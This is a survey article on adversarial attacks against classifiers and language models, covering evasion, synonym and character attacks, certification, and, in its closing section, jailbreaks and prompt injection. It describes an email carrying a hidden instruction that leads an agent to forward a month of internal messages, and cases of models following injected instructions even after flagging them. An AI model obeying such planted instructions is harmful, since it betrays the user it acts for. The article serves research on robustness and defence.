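# Adversarial attacks on text, speech, tabular and reinforcement-learning systems, and their effectiveness in deployment

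## What an adversarial example is, and how attacks are described

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning system err, and feeding it to the system is an adversarial attack. The best-known examples are photographs altered so slightly that people cannot see the difference, yet an image classifier mislabels them, often with high confidence. The same weakness appears wherever an opponent can influence a trained model's inputs, including in spam filters, malware scanners, voice assistants and game-playing agents. Researchers call these evasion attacks because they act on a trained model through its inputs, whereas poisoning attacks tamper with the data the model learns from.

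Research on the subject began with spam. By 2004 spammers had learned to beat statistical mail filters by adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up suspicious words with stray punctuation. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated this as a game between filter and spammer. Each change to a message reduces the spammer's gain, so the spammer stops when the changes would outweigh the benefit of fooling the filter. The paper assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. A year later *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped that assumption and studied how an outsider could learn enough about a simple filter to get past it.

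Deep image networks became part of this research in December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli's history of the field, *Wild Patterns* (2017), Szegedy and colleagues were studying what a network had learned, not security. They expected that changing the network's answer would take a visible change to the picture, but found that almost invisible changes were enough. The definition that became standard came out of image research and rests on assumptions from that setting.

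### Scores, boundaries and the definition

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a label. The features of a digital image are its pixel values; those of an email might be word counts. Most classifiers compute a score from the features and compare it with a threshold. A mail filter might label an email spam whenever its score is above zero. The inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, a surface that divides the space of all possible inputs into a spam side and a legitimate side. (With more than two labels, the classifier computes a score for each and picks the label with the highest.) Training adjusts the function until it labels known examples correctly, but those examples occupy very little of the space. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013)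 points out that training does little to determine the score far from those examples.

Now take an input $x$ that the classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example is an input $x+d$ for which

$$f(x+d) \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \|d\| \le e.$$

Here $d$ is the change, $e$ is the limit on its size, and the double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring size. Researchers working on images mostly use two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single feature, and the $\ell_2$ norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which means no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

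The limit on the size of the change is used in place of a judgement about whether the input's meaning has changed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states the assumption that a change this small does not alter the input's true class, so the model's label should not change either.

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an input that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. This measures a network's instability well but its security poorly, because an input that only just crosses the decision boundary fails as an attack once the defender shifts the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore assumed an attacker who uses all of the permitted change to push the score as far as possible.

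### The linear case

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Suppose a linear spam filter uses three features with weights (2, −1, 0.5), and the input is (0.5, 0.6, 0.4). The score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is above zero, so the filter labels the input as spam.

Suppose the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.2. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker reduces the features with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, each by 0.2. Changing the first feature lowers the score by 0.4, the second by 0.2 and the third by 0.1. In general, the largest possible fall is the limit times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7. The new input is (0.3, 0.8, 0.2) and its score is −0.1, so the filter lets it through.

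The attack in the three-feature example becomes much more effective when there are thousands of features. If there are $n$ features and the average size of a weight is $m$, the score can fall by at most $e \times m \times n$, which grows in proportion to the number of features even though the limit on each one stays the same. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, has 3,072 colour values. If every weight has size 0.01, a limit of 8/255 on each value allows the score to move by about 0.96. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.017, some 55 times less, because its pushes up and down mostly cancel. A model can therefore withstand ordinary noise and still fail against a chosen change.

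Growth in the possible fall would be harmless if the score grew equally fast, because vulnerability depends on the size of the score relative to the weights. The straight-line distance from an input to the boundary is the size of the score divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. In the example, this is 0.6 / 2.29, or about 0.26. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) accordingly gives the condition for small adversarial changes as a score much smaller than that length.

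Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and tested it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% on attacked ones, where the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of its range. That is a large change, though people can still read the digits.

They also proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason, since networks behave almost linearly around any given input. The evidence is against at least the strict form of this claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network bends more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. A function can bend often and still rise steadily, so the arithmetic may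 still be a rough guide for deep networks, but it is exact only for linear models. Theorists have kept looking for a better explanation, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) cites five earlier attempts.

### Threat models

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and which changes the attacker can make. A claim that a model is robust only means something relative to a threat model.

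Attackers' goals differ more than the formal definition suggests. An attacker may accept any wrong label or need a particular one. A malware writer wants the scanner to label a malicious program harmless, and gains nothing if it labels a harmless program malicious. For one large image dataset, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) required attacks to produce a specific wrong label, because mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may matter very little.

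Attacks are usually divided by how much the attacker knows. White-box attacks use full knowledge of the model, while black-box attacks rely on observing its outputs or have no access at all. Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker is wholly ignorant. Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, has to know what sort of evidence it uses, because adding code that never runs will not affect a detector that watches programs running. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing a defence on the assumption that the attacker knows how it works, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. The defender may still keep a secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system.

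The permitted changes depend on the type of input. For images, a limit on the norm of the change is enough to define them. A change is feasible if the attacker could make it and the result is still a valid input. In PDF files, which Biggio and colleagues used as their test case, the attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it, and one addition may change several features at once.

The attacker's budget may be a distance, a number of queries or a sum of money. Athalye and colleagues object to defences that assume an attacker has little computing power, because a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. It is more reasonable to assume a limit on queries to a live service, because the operator can enforce it.

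In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target prepares the attack on a substitute model and hopes that it also works on the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured how often this happened among six small models trained on handwritten digits, and found rates from 2% to 87.1%. The highest rate came from two linear classifiers that differed only in a training setting, and the lowest from pairs of models with quite different designs. The sizes of the changes to the inputs also varied, so these rates are not strictly comparable. Still, a transfer rate depends on both models, so it is a mistake to quote one for "black-box attacks" in general.

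### Measuring success and building resistance

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. Reports should give the goal and the number of attempts along with the rate. For example, an attack that works 10% of the time will work at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time, and both figures are accurate. An attack that succeeds against one model may also still fail against the whole deployed system, which is the attacker's actual target.

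Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model still handles correctly under a specified attack. Robust accuracy and attack success rate do not necessarily add up to 100%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) surveyed the models in RobustBench, a public catalogue of defended image classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% of images attacked at the 8/255 limit. It therefore gets about 25% of images wrong under attack, but the attack overturns only about 20% of the answers that were originally right.

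Testing accuracy at a single limit on the size of the change can also mislead. Biggio and Roli prefer a curve that shows accuracy as the limit increases, because whichever of two classifiers is more accurate on clean data may lose its accuracy sooner.

The main way of raising robust accuracy is adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with a quick, one-step attack and cut a digit classifier's error on attacked images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the idea its standard form:

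$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le e} L(\theta,\, x+d,\, y)\Big].$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, $y$ for the correct label, and $L$ for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each training input that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer part is the training, which chooses $\theta$ to make the average of those worst losses as small as possible. In practice, the trainer alternates between attacking the current model and updating it on the results.

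This gave 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2017. The highest figure Bunzel lists is 75.28%, a large advance even allowing for differences between the attacks used in testing, but the mean over 98 defended models is 53.44%. The most robust model is also less accurate on clean images, about six points below the 99.5% of the best undefended classifier. The field has worked longest, and with the clearest rules, on images altered within a small norm limit, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe even this "toy" version of the problem as largely unsolved.

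Another weakness of robust accuracy is that it depends on the attack used in the test, and a better attack can only lower it. Certified robustness removes this dependence by proving that no change within a stated set can alter the output on a given input. In the linear example, the score was 0.6 and the largest fall is 3.5 times the limit, so no attack can change the label if the limit is below 0.6 / 3.5, or about 0.171. For a deep network, finding the exact worst case usually takes too much computation, so a certifier proves a cautious bound and may fail to certify inputs that are in fact safe. The proof also applies only to the stated set of changes, so a certificate against small pixel changes does not cover a rotated picture.

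### Why a defence must face an adaptive attack

In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive attempt got 0.025% of the files past a nonlinear version of the detector, and they suggested that its nonlinearity protected it. According to Biggio and Roli, the attack was suited to linear classifiers, and nonlinear detectors of this kind also proved vulnerable once researchers designed an attack for nonlinear classifiers, as Šrndić and Laskov later showed.

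An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. The best-known demonstration of why this matters is a 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues. It examined nine defences newly accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which were claimed to have white-box robustness, but without proofs. (One was strictly a method for detecting attacks and had not been offered as a defence.) Seven relied on what the study calls obfuscated gradients. Standard attacks follow the gradient, the list of slopes that shows, for each feature, which direction of change increases the model's error. These seven defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness or a processing step that has no slope. Adversarial examples still existed, but the standard attacks failed to find them.

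Using attacks tailored to each defence, the study circumvented six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, with a success rate of 45%. One defence, which randomly resized and padded images, had kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack in its original paper, but its accuracy fell to zero in the study. Another, which combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels, fell from a reported 80% to 30%, below the 47% that the study measured for adversarial training alone. Only two defences performed as claimed. Both were forms of adversarial training, and the claims for one of them had been very modest.

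Some of the failures could have been spotted in advance. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, so if a defence does worse against black-box attacks, its white-box test was faulty. An attacker who can change the input without limit should always succeed, so an attack that still fails without a limit is a bad attack. Carlini and colleagues concluded that tests with non-adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility". Adaptive tests are much better evidence. They can refute a defence with one working attack, but they can't prove it secure, because a later attack may still succeed.

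### Four assumptions of the image case

The standard definition assumes that inputs vary continuously. A pixel can become slightly brighter, for example, which lets an attack follow a gradient. Rando and colleagues note that gradient-based methods are much less effective on text because words are discrete.

It also assumes that a small change goes unnoticed and preserves the meaning, but adding one "not" can reverse a sentence. In a malicious program, the size of the change may not matter as long as the program still works.

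The assumption that an attacker can make any change holds for laboratory attacks on images, where the attacker sets the pixel values directly. Someone attacking a malware detector must instead alter a real file, in what researchers call the problem space, and accept whatever features the detector computes from it.

Finally, an image classifier handles each photograph independently of the others, which fits Dalvi and colleagues' description of classification as "stateless". By contrast, an agent that plays a game acts on a stream of observations, and each move affects what it observes next.

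## Text classifiers: changes that keep the meaning

Even the smallest change to a text replaces, adds or removes a whole character, and a reader can nearly always see it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that the indistinguishable changes used to define adversarial examples for images have no clear counterpart in text.

Researchers replaced the limit on size with a limit on meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, required an adversarial text $x'$ to satisfy

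$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \ge s,$$

where Sim is a similarity score that a program computes and $s$ is a threshold. The score stands in for a person. What really limits the attacker is that a reader must still give the text the same label, because a disguised insult that nobody recognises as an insult has failed. Much of the argument over attacks on text is about how well such scores match readers.

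Attackers differ in what else they have to preserve. Morris and colleagues list four possible constraints: the text keeps its meaning, stays grammatical, stays close to the original spelling, and arouses no suspicion. A student disguising a plagiarised essay needs good grammar. Someone distributing a pirated document may not need to avoid suspicion, since the readers know it has been tampered with and want it anyway.

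### Characters, words and sentences

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a model that read news items letter by letter and sorted them into four topics. Letters cannot change gradually, but the gradient at the current letter still gives a rough estimate of how each possible swap would change the model's error, so the attack need not try them all. It could change up to a tenth of the characters and typically changed about 4%. It made the undefended model choose a wrong topic for 98% of texts, and adversarial training reduced this only to 69%. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7%. The model's internal representations may explain why it did so much worse than people, since the misspelling "loral" for "local" ended up closest to words like "moral" and "coral".

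Some character changes are nearly invisible. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, gives the Latin and Cyrillic letters "a" different numbers although they look the same on screen. It also includes characters that display nothing. An attacker can use either kind so that a reader sees the original text while the model receives a different sequence. A service can prevent much of this by converting look-alikes to one form and deleting invisible characters before passing the text to the model, though some scripts need a few of the invisible ones.

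Arabic diacritics, which indicate vowels, are visible but optional. Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, found that inserting them cut the accuracy of some sentiment classifiers by 92%. The tweets used for training contained no diacritics, so the models had not learned to handle them. Stripping the marks would probably restore most of the accuracy, but it would also lose some information, because a different vowel can make a different Arabic word.

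Word-level attacks typically replace words with synonyms. The best known is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues tested mainly on BERT, a Google language model then among the strongest available. TextFooler estimates which words matter most to the model's answer and replaces them with words of similar meaning until the label changes. It needs the model's confidence scores but no access to its internals. On long IMDB film reviews, which the model had to label positive or negative, BERT's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 13.6% with 6.1% of the words changed. On single-sentence reviews, it fell from 86.0% to 11.5% with 16.7% changed. The choice of which words to replace mattered a great deal. When the researchers replaced the same share of words at random positions in the single-sentence reviews, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

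TextFooler's examples transferred poorly between models on the long reviews. When a text fooled one of the three models tested, each of the other two still labeled it correctly 75% to 90% of the time. An attacker who cannot query the target would therefore succeed much less often than one who can.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a sentence to the original text without changing the rest. The models they tested answered questions about Wikipedia paragraphs by picking out a phrase. One question asked for the quarterback who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer, given in the paragraph, was John Elway. The added sentence mentioned a quarterback called Jeff Dean and his jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

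Across sixteen published models, such sentences cut the average F1 score, a measure of overlap between the given and the correct answer, from 75.4 to 36.4. The attack tried several sentences per question and kept the one that lowered the score most. People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mainly because people tested several times on the same question eventually make a mistake. With one randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2, while the four models studied most closely scored between 39 and 47.

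Jia and Liang pointed out that the reading models failed in the opposite way from image classifiers, which are too sensitive because they react to changes that mean nothing. The reading models were too stable, treating a sentence about a different event as if it answered the question because the two shared words.

By 2020 there were so many attacks that comparing them had become difficult. The software library TextAttack made this easier by splitting each attack into parts, such as the permitted changes, the search procedure and the constraints, which researchers can swap one at a time. Morris and colleagues used it to compare TextFooler with an older attack based on a genetic algorithm. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher because it used looser rules about what counts as a synonym. Under identical constraints, the older search succeeded slightly more often, though it needed over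 40 times as many queries.

### When two texts mean the same

A few published examples show why those rules matter. In one film review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model changed its label from positive to negative, which was correct because the meaning had changed and most readers would also judge the new text negative.

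HotFlip can also change whole words, which produced a subtler case. A negative review called "Enigma" a good name for such an obtuse film, and changing "good" to "terrific" changed the classifier's label. The praise is sarcastic, so the review is still negative, and the new label is an error if the task is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The same substitution would not be a fair test of a classifier that predicts star ratings, because a stronger word might justify a different rating in many reviews.

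Keeping the meaning and keeping the correct label are separate requirements. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes modern from early modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but changes the correct label. Jin and colleagues give an example from a task where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid in a red hat, but "a girl is running" does not, though "girl" might pass for a near-synonym of "kid" in a film review.

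Adversarial examples become scarce under strict rules for preserving meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed at most two word substitutions per sentence and required each new word to be a close synonym of the same part of speech. They found adversarial examples for only 41 sentences, 2% of those their sentiment classifier had labelled correctly.

### What readers made of the published attacks

Jin and colleagues asked people to assess their examples, with two judges for each text. For short film reviews, people gave the original and altered versions the same label 92% of the time and rated their similarity at 0.91 out of 1 on average. Morris and colleagues objected to asking whether two texts are "similar", because texts that differ by a few words are similar even if those words reverse the message.

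Judges rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts. Judges shown a mix of real and altered sentences told them apart 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then raised the similarity thresholds until readers agreed that the meaning survived, and added the grammar checker to the attack. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on five datasets fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. Removing the grammar check raised success by two points at most. Removing the strict limit on word similarity brought it back to between 53% and 87%, because most of the original successes had depended on words that were not really synonyms.

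In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) reached an even harsher estimate, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks by four methods did not preserve meaning. They showed crowd workers individual substitutions and counted one as valid if its average rating was at least "somewhat agree". About 24% of TextFooler's substitutions passed when workers saw them in context. An attack usually changes several words, and they counted it as preserving meaning only if every change was valid. If each change independently has a 24% chance of passing, two both pass about 6% of the time and three all pass about 1% of the time.

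This calculation sets a strict standard, because one awkward word in a long review rarely changes the opinion it expresses. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested directly whether readers still chose the correct label. They showed 378 people original reviews and reviews altered by nine word-based attacks. Readers labelled 71.9% of the altered texts correctly, against 88.8% of the originals. The results varied widely between attacks. The figure for TextFooler was 85.9%, not significantly below the originals, but it was only 55.4%, little better than chance, for two attacks that use a language model to propose the new words.

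The same readers identified 60.3% of the altered texts as changed by a computer. They knew some texts had been altered, which must have made them more suspicious than people scrolling through a website. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that unnatural text is no real threat wherever people read it. That holds for phishing emails, which have to look genuine, but less so for abuse, since an oddly worded insult can still hurt its target.

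People also have limited success writing these attacks. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), volunteers tried to fool a classifier by changing words by hand while keeping the sentiment and making the text sound natural. They succeeded 49% of the time. That is well above the tightened TextFooler's 5% to 15%, so the strict automatic checks probably exclude some valid attacks along with the invalid ones.

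### Training, detection and proof

Adversarial training has had mixed results on text. Jin and colleagues retrained BERT on adversarial examples from TextFooler and raised its accuracy on short reviews under attack from 11.5% to 18.7%. Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment and found no significant gain.

Hauser and colleagues did better with a method that needs less computation. They trained the model on texts with randomly chosen near-synonyms swapped in, then averaged its answers over eight randomly altered copies of each input when it was used. This cut TextFooler's success rate on news items from 85% to 4%. But the averaging was tested on attacks that had already succeeded against the model, and reversing those is easier than withstanding an adaptive attack designed to survive the averaging.

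Another approach is to look for the substituted words. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model originally trained to spot replaced words, then hides the most suspicious ones and checks whether the classifier's confidence shifts. An adversarial text usually sits just across the decision boundary, so hiding the words that pushed it there should change the confidence a lot. The method needs only two queries to the classifier, which makes it practical for a busy service. However, it relies on the same awkward wording that readers noticed, so it would have fewer signs to detect if the synonyms were good. It also assumes an attacker who can query the classifier but does not design the text to evade the detector.

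In certification, the defender fixes a list of allowed synonyms for each word, then tries to prove that no combination of these replacements changes the label. Checking every combination individually is infeasible because a 20-word review with eight alternatives for each word has $9^{20}$ versions, about 12 billion billion.

The proof is easy for a simple model. Suppose a linear classifier adds up one number per word and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. "Gripping" contributes 1.2, "but" −0.2 and "long" −0.3, for a total of 0.7. If the worst allowed synonym for "gripping" contributes 0.9 and the worst for "long" −0.6, the lowest possible total is 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.1. This is still above zero, so no allowed substitution can change the label, and proving it takes only one pass through each word's list of synonyms.

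Deep networks first convert each word into a list of numbers, then combine those numbers. Interval bound propagation, which two groups applied to text in 2019, finds the range of each number across a word and its synonyms, then calculates the range of possible values after each layer of the network. If the correct label's lowest possible score still exceeds every other label's highest, the input is certified. The ranges include many combinations of numbers that correspond to no word, so the bounds are especially conservative.

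Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, bound the model's slopes and curvature instead. If $M_j$ is the steepest slope of an output $F$ with respect to input number $j$, and $T_{jk}$ is the largest curvature for a pair of inputs, then a change $d$ can move the output by at most

$$\sum_j M_j\,|d_j| \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{jk}\,|d_j|\,|d_k|.$$

$M_j$ limits the slope over the whole range of inputs, so the first sum is already a valid bound, and adding the second can only loosen it. The curvature term is more useful in training, where penalising it makes the model smoother.

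The paper's main result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" for a model that sorts Yahoo! Answers questions into ten topics, 23.4 points above the same researchers' previous method. The researchers attacked 1,000 texts that the model had already classified correctly and counted how many it still got right, so the figure is not the share of texts with a proof of robustness. The model's accuracy on clean text was only 63.3%, about nine points below that of ordinary training. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly 57% of all texts classified correctly under attack, against 49% for the older method, an improvement of about eight points rather than 23.

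Even a valid certificate for word substitution covers only the synonyms on the defender's list. Bouri and colleagues acknowledge that assuming knowledge of the attacker's synonyms is often unrealistic, and their method does not yet handle deleted words. They also tested it only on two older types of network, not on the kind of language model now in general use. Any errors in the list also carry over into the proof. If the list treats "baffling" as a synonym of "riveting", a model certified on a review must give it the same label with either word, even if the swap turns a good review into a bad one.

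### From Perspective to current models

In 2017 Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested Perspective, Google's commercial service for scoring how toxic a comment is. Ebrahimi and colleagues recount that putting spaces or dots between letters could change the score drastically. The attack needed no knowledge of the model, and people could still read the comment. In 2019 another team reported attacks on Perspective and Facebook's fastText. These experiments measured a model's output, not whether abusive comments got past a website's moderators. They are also weak evidence about the model behind Perspective today, since operators can replace such models at any time. Google has since given Gmail a text encoder designed to tolerate spelling tricks.

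Papers on new word-based attacks still report large drops in accuracy. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, cut one classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an older attack cut it only to 27.6%. Their method changed almost twice as many words as the older one and set no minimum similarity to the original text. It chose words that fit the surrounding sentence, but Hauser and colleagues had already observed that such words may change the meaning. For example, "dull" fits in "the film was superb" as well as "superb" does. Unless readers check the altered texts, it is hard to know how much of the drop comes from the model's errors and how much from changes in meaning.

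Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *JevAdvBench*. They attacked Jev, a commercial language model from TypeSafe. Jev answers questions about an input with a probability, a choice from given options or a level on a scale instead of writing text, and other software acts on the answer. The researchers attacked only questions that Jev had answered correctly and discarded altered versions that changed the correct answer. They also repeated each query to measure how often Jev's answer changed by chance, and found that it did in 0.17% of cases. They then tried the remaining altered texts, without further adjustment, on eight open models of the same general type.

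| Change to the input | Correct answers overturned, Jev | Range over eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered options | 2.4% | 0–4.9% |
| Paraphrased sentence | 8.0% | 5.3–13.6% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3.2–10.4% |
| Character edits | 24.1% | 6.7–12.7% |
| A third party's opinion | 57.5% | 53.8–90.8% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 47.5–87.1% |
| A flawed argument | 77.2% | 55.0–96.0% |

The surface edits that dominated a decade of research had little effect. Even character edits succeeded only 24.1% of the time, and a successful attack needed a median of 578 attempts, so a service that limits queries faces less danger than that rate suggests. Adding an argument for a wrong answer worked about three times in four, usually within 24 queries. In one example, a customer asked how many virtual cards they could create per day, and Jev correctly classified the question as about limits. When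 the message also argued that the answer must be the account balance, Jev chose "balance" with confidence of at least 0.96. Such arguments contained no command, yet they were nearly as effective as prompt injection, which overturned 92.0% of answers.

These results resemble Jia and Liang's more than TextFooler's. The models have become much better at handling rewording that keeps the meaning, but added text that should not affect their answers still does. The evidence is weaker because language models did most of the checking that an altered text kept its correct answer, and because the answer key for 586 of the 862 questions came from Jev's own consistent responses. Without the checks, one attack that added options almost identical to the correct one would have scored 38.4% instead of 8.3%. But an error in the key would affect every type of attack, so it is unlikely to explain the wide gap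 between synonym attacks and argument attacks.

Other models score texts so that a system can choose among them. A search engine may use a retriever to find candidate passages and a reranker to put them in order. A reward model scores another language model's answers during training, so that training can favour better ones. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied all three together because each fails when it scores a bad text above a good one.

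This test partly avoids the problem of judging whether a change keeps the meaning, because an attacker who wants an irrelevant passage to rank first can change what it says as long as it stays irrelevant. Inserting the user's query into the passage, for example, can raise its score without making it more useful. Adding an unrelated sentence to a good text was judged by a much looser criterion. It counted as a successful attack if the score rose at all, even if no ranking changed, so those success rates are not comparable with the rest.

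Tamber and colleagues found that adversarial training against one type of attack often gave poor protection against others. For example, inserted text could still cause errors in models that resisted word substitutions. Training on several types at once worked better and also improved performance on ordinary inputs. They warn that a model can seem more robust than it is if the attack is allowed too few attempts. This matters most for reward models, because training a language model with one involves trying enormous numbers of answers and reinforcing those that score well, whether or not they are good. Reward models trained against the combined attacks were harder to exploit in this way, and the language models trained with them behaved better.

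## Language models: text that is read as an instruction

An adversarial text can only make a text classifier return a wrong label or score. Attackers can aim for much more with a general-purpose language model because it generates text and, when developers build it into an agent, its output also triggers actions. An agent is a system in which the model can browse the web, read email or run programs.

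### Attackers, victims and success

A spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter harms whoever relies on that filter. The attack succeeds if the filter mislabels a message that readers still recognise as spam.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the model's own user, who wants something the developer has barred, such as help with making a weapon. If the attack succeeds, the harm falls on other people. Success is hard to define, because a model can comply and still give a useless answer. In *Security of Deep Research Agents*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that safety tests for ordinary chat check only whether the model refuses. They argue that for systems that write long reports, it matters more whether someone could act on the result.

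In a prompt injection, the victim is the model's user. The attacker puts an instruction into something the model will read on the user's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a spoken recording, and succeeds if the model follows it. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for its model Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's tests, describes an email containing a hidden instruction to forward a month of internal messages. When the user tells an agent to summarise the inbox, the agent forwards the messages as if the user had requested it. The attacker doesn't need to choose a victim, because the same email can go to thousands of inboxes.

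Security researchers often call a jailbreak "direct" prompt injection, and call it "indirect" when the instruction is hidden in content the model reads. A model can refuse a jailbreak, and the user loses only something they should not have had. But if an agent abandons an honest user's task whenever it reads a suspicious sentence, an attacker can stop the work by planting one.

### One stream of text

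An application built on a language model combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any data it has just fetched into a single sequence of text. The model receives the instructions and data in the same form, as tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts what should come next.

Older software can keep instructions separate from data. For example, a well-written program sends a database its command and a customer's name through separate channels, so the database will not execute the name, whatever characters it contains. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) explains that applications built on language models have no reliable equivalent.

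Developers mark where outside text begins and ends, and they train models to prioritize the developers' instructions over anything on a web page. But a model learns to follow those markers only from examples, so it may fail to follow them with unfamiliar text.

A filter cannot simply delete every instruction from the data, because users often want an agent to follow an installation guide or deal with the requests in an email. Whether a sentence is a legitimate instruction or an injection depends on who wrote it and what the user wanted, and it may be impossible to tell either from the wording. Recognising an injection does not always stop a model from obeying it. Khodayari and colleagues saw six cases in which a model pointed out the injected instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

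OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Developers can still limit the damage by fixing an agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. Luo and colleagues note that a fixed plan can protect actions such as sending a file, but not the direction of a research agent's work. Such an agent is useful because it changes its plans in response to what it reads.

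### Twelve defences and the trouble with fixed tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection. Most of the papers proposing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The researchers mostly kept each defence's own definition of a successful attack, such as producing harmful content or taking an unauthorised action, and gave the attacker a generous computing budget.

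Two of the defences against prompt injection change only the wording of the prompt. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Ready-made attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

The original papers had mostly tested their defences with fixed collections of attacks that worked on earlier models, or with general-purpose attack programs that nobody had adapted to the defence. Image researchers had learned to distrust such tests years before, but they had strong automatic attacks to use instead. For language models, Nasr and colleagues found that automatic attacks were slow and unreliable, and that skilled people often did better by trial and error. No standard attack on language models is yet strong enough for its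 failure to be much evidence that a defence works.

The researchers deliberately did not examine how much harder each defence makes an attack. They also tested each defence alone, whereas a commercial product may combine several and cut off a user who makes thousands of suspicious attempts. The tests differed between defences, so the rates can't be used to rank them.

A fixed test set can therefore show that a defence is bad but not that it is good. It remains useful for checking that an update has not reopened an old weakness, but it stops being informative once models score too well on it. In July 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) announced that the company's latest models had reached this point, called saturation, on the common robustness tests. OpenAI had trained an automated attacker to find new weaknesses instead.

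### Injections on the public web

Most early evidence on prompt injection came from laboratories. Khodayari and colleagues looked for prompt injections that website owners and others had published on the web. They searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public web archive. Their sample contained 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).
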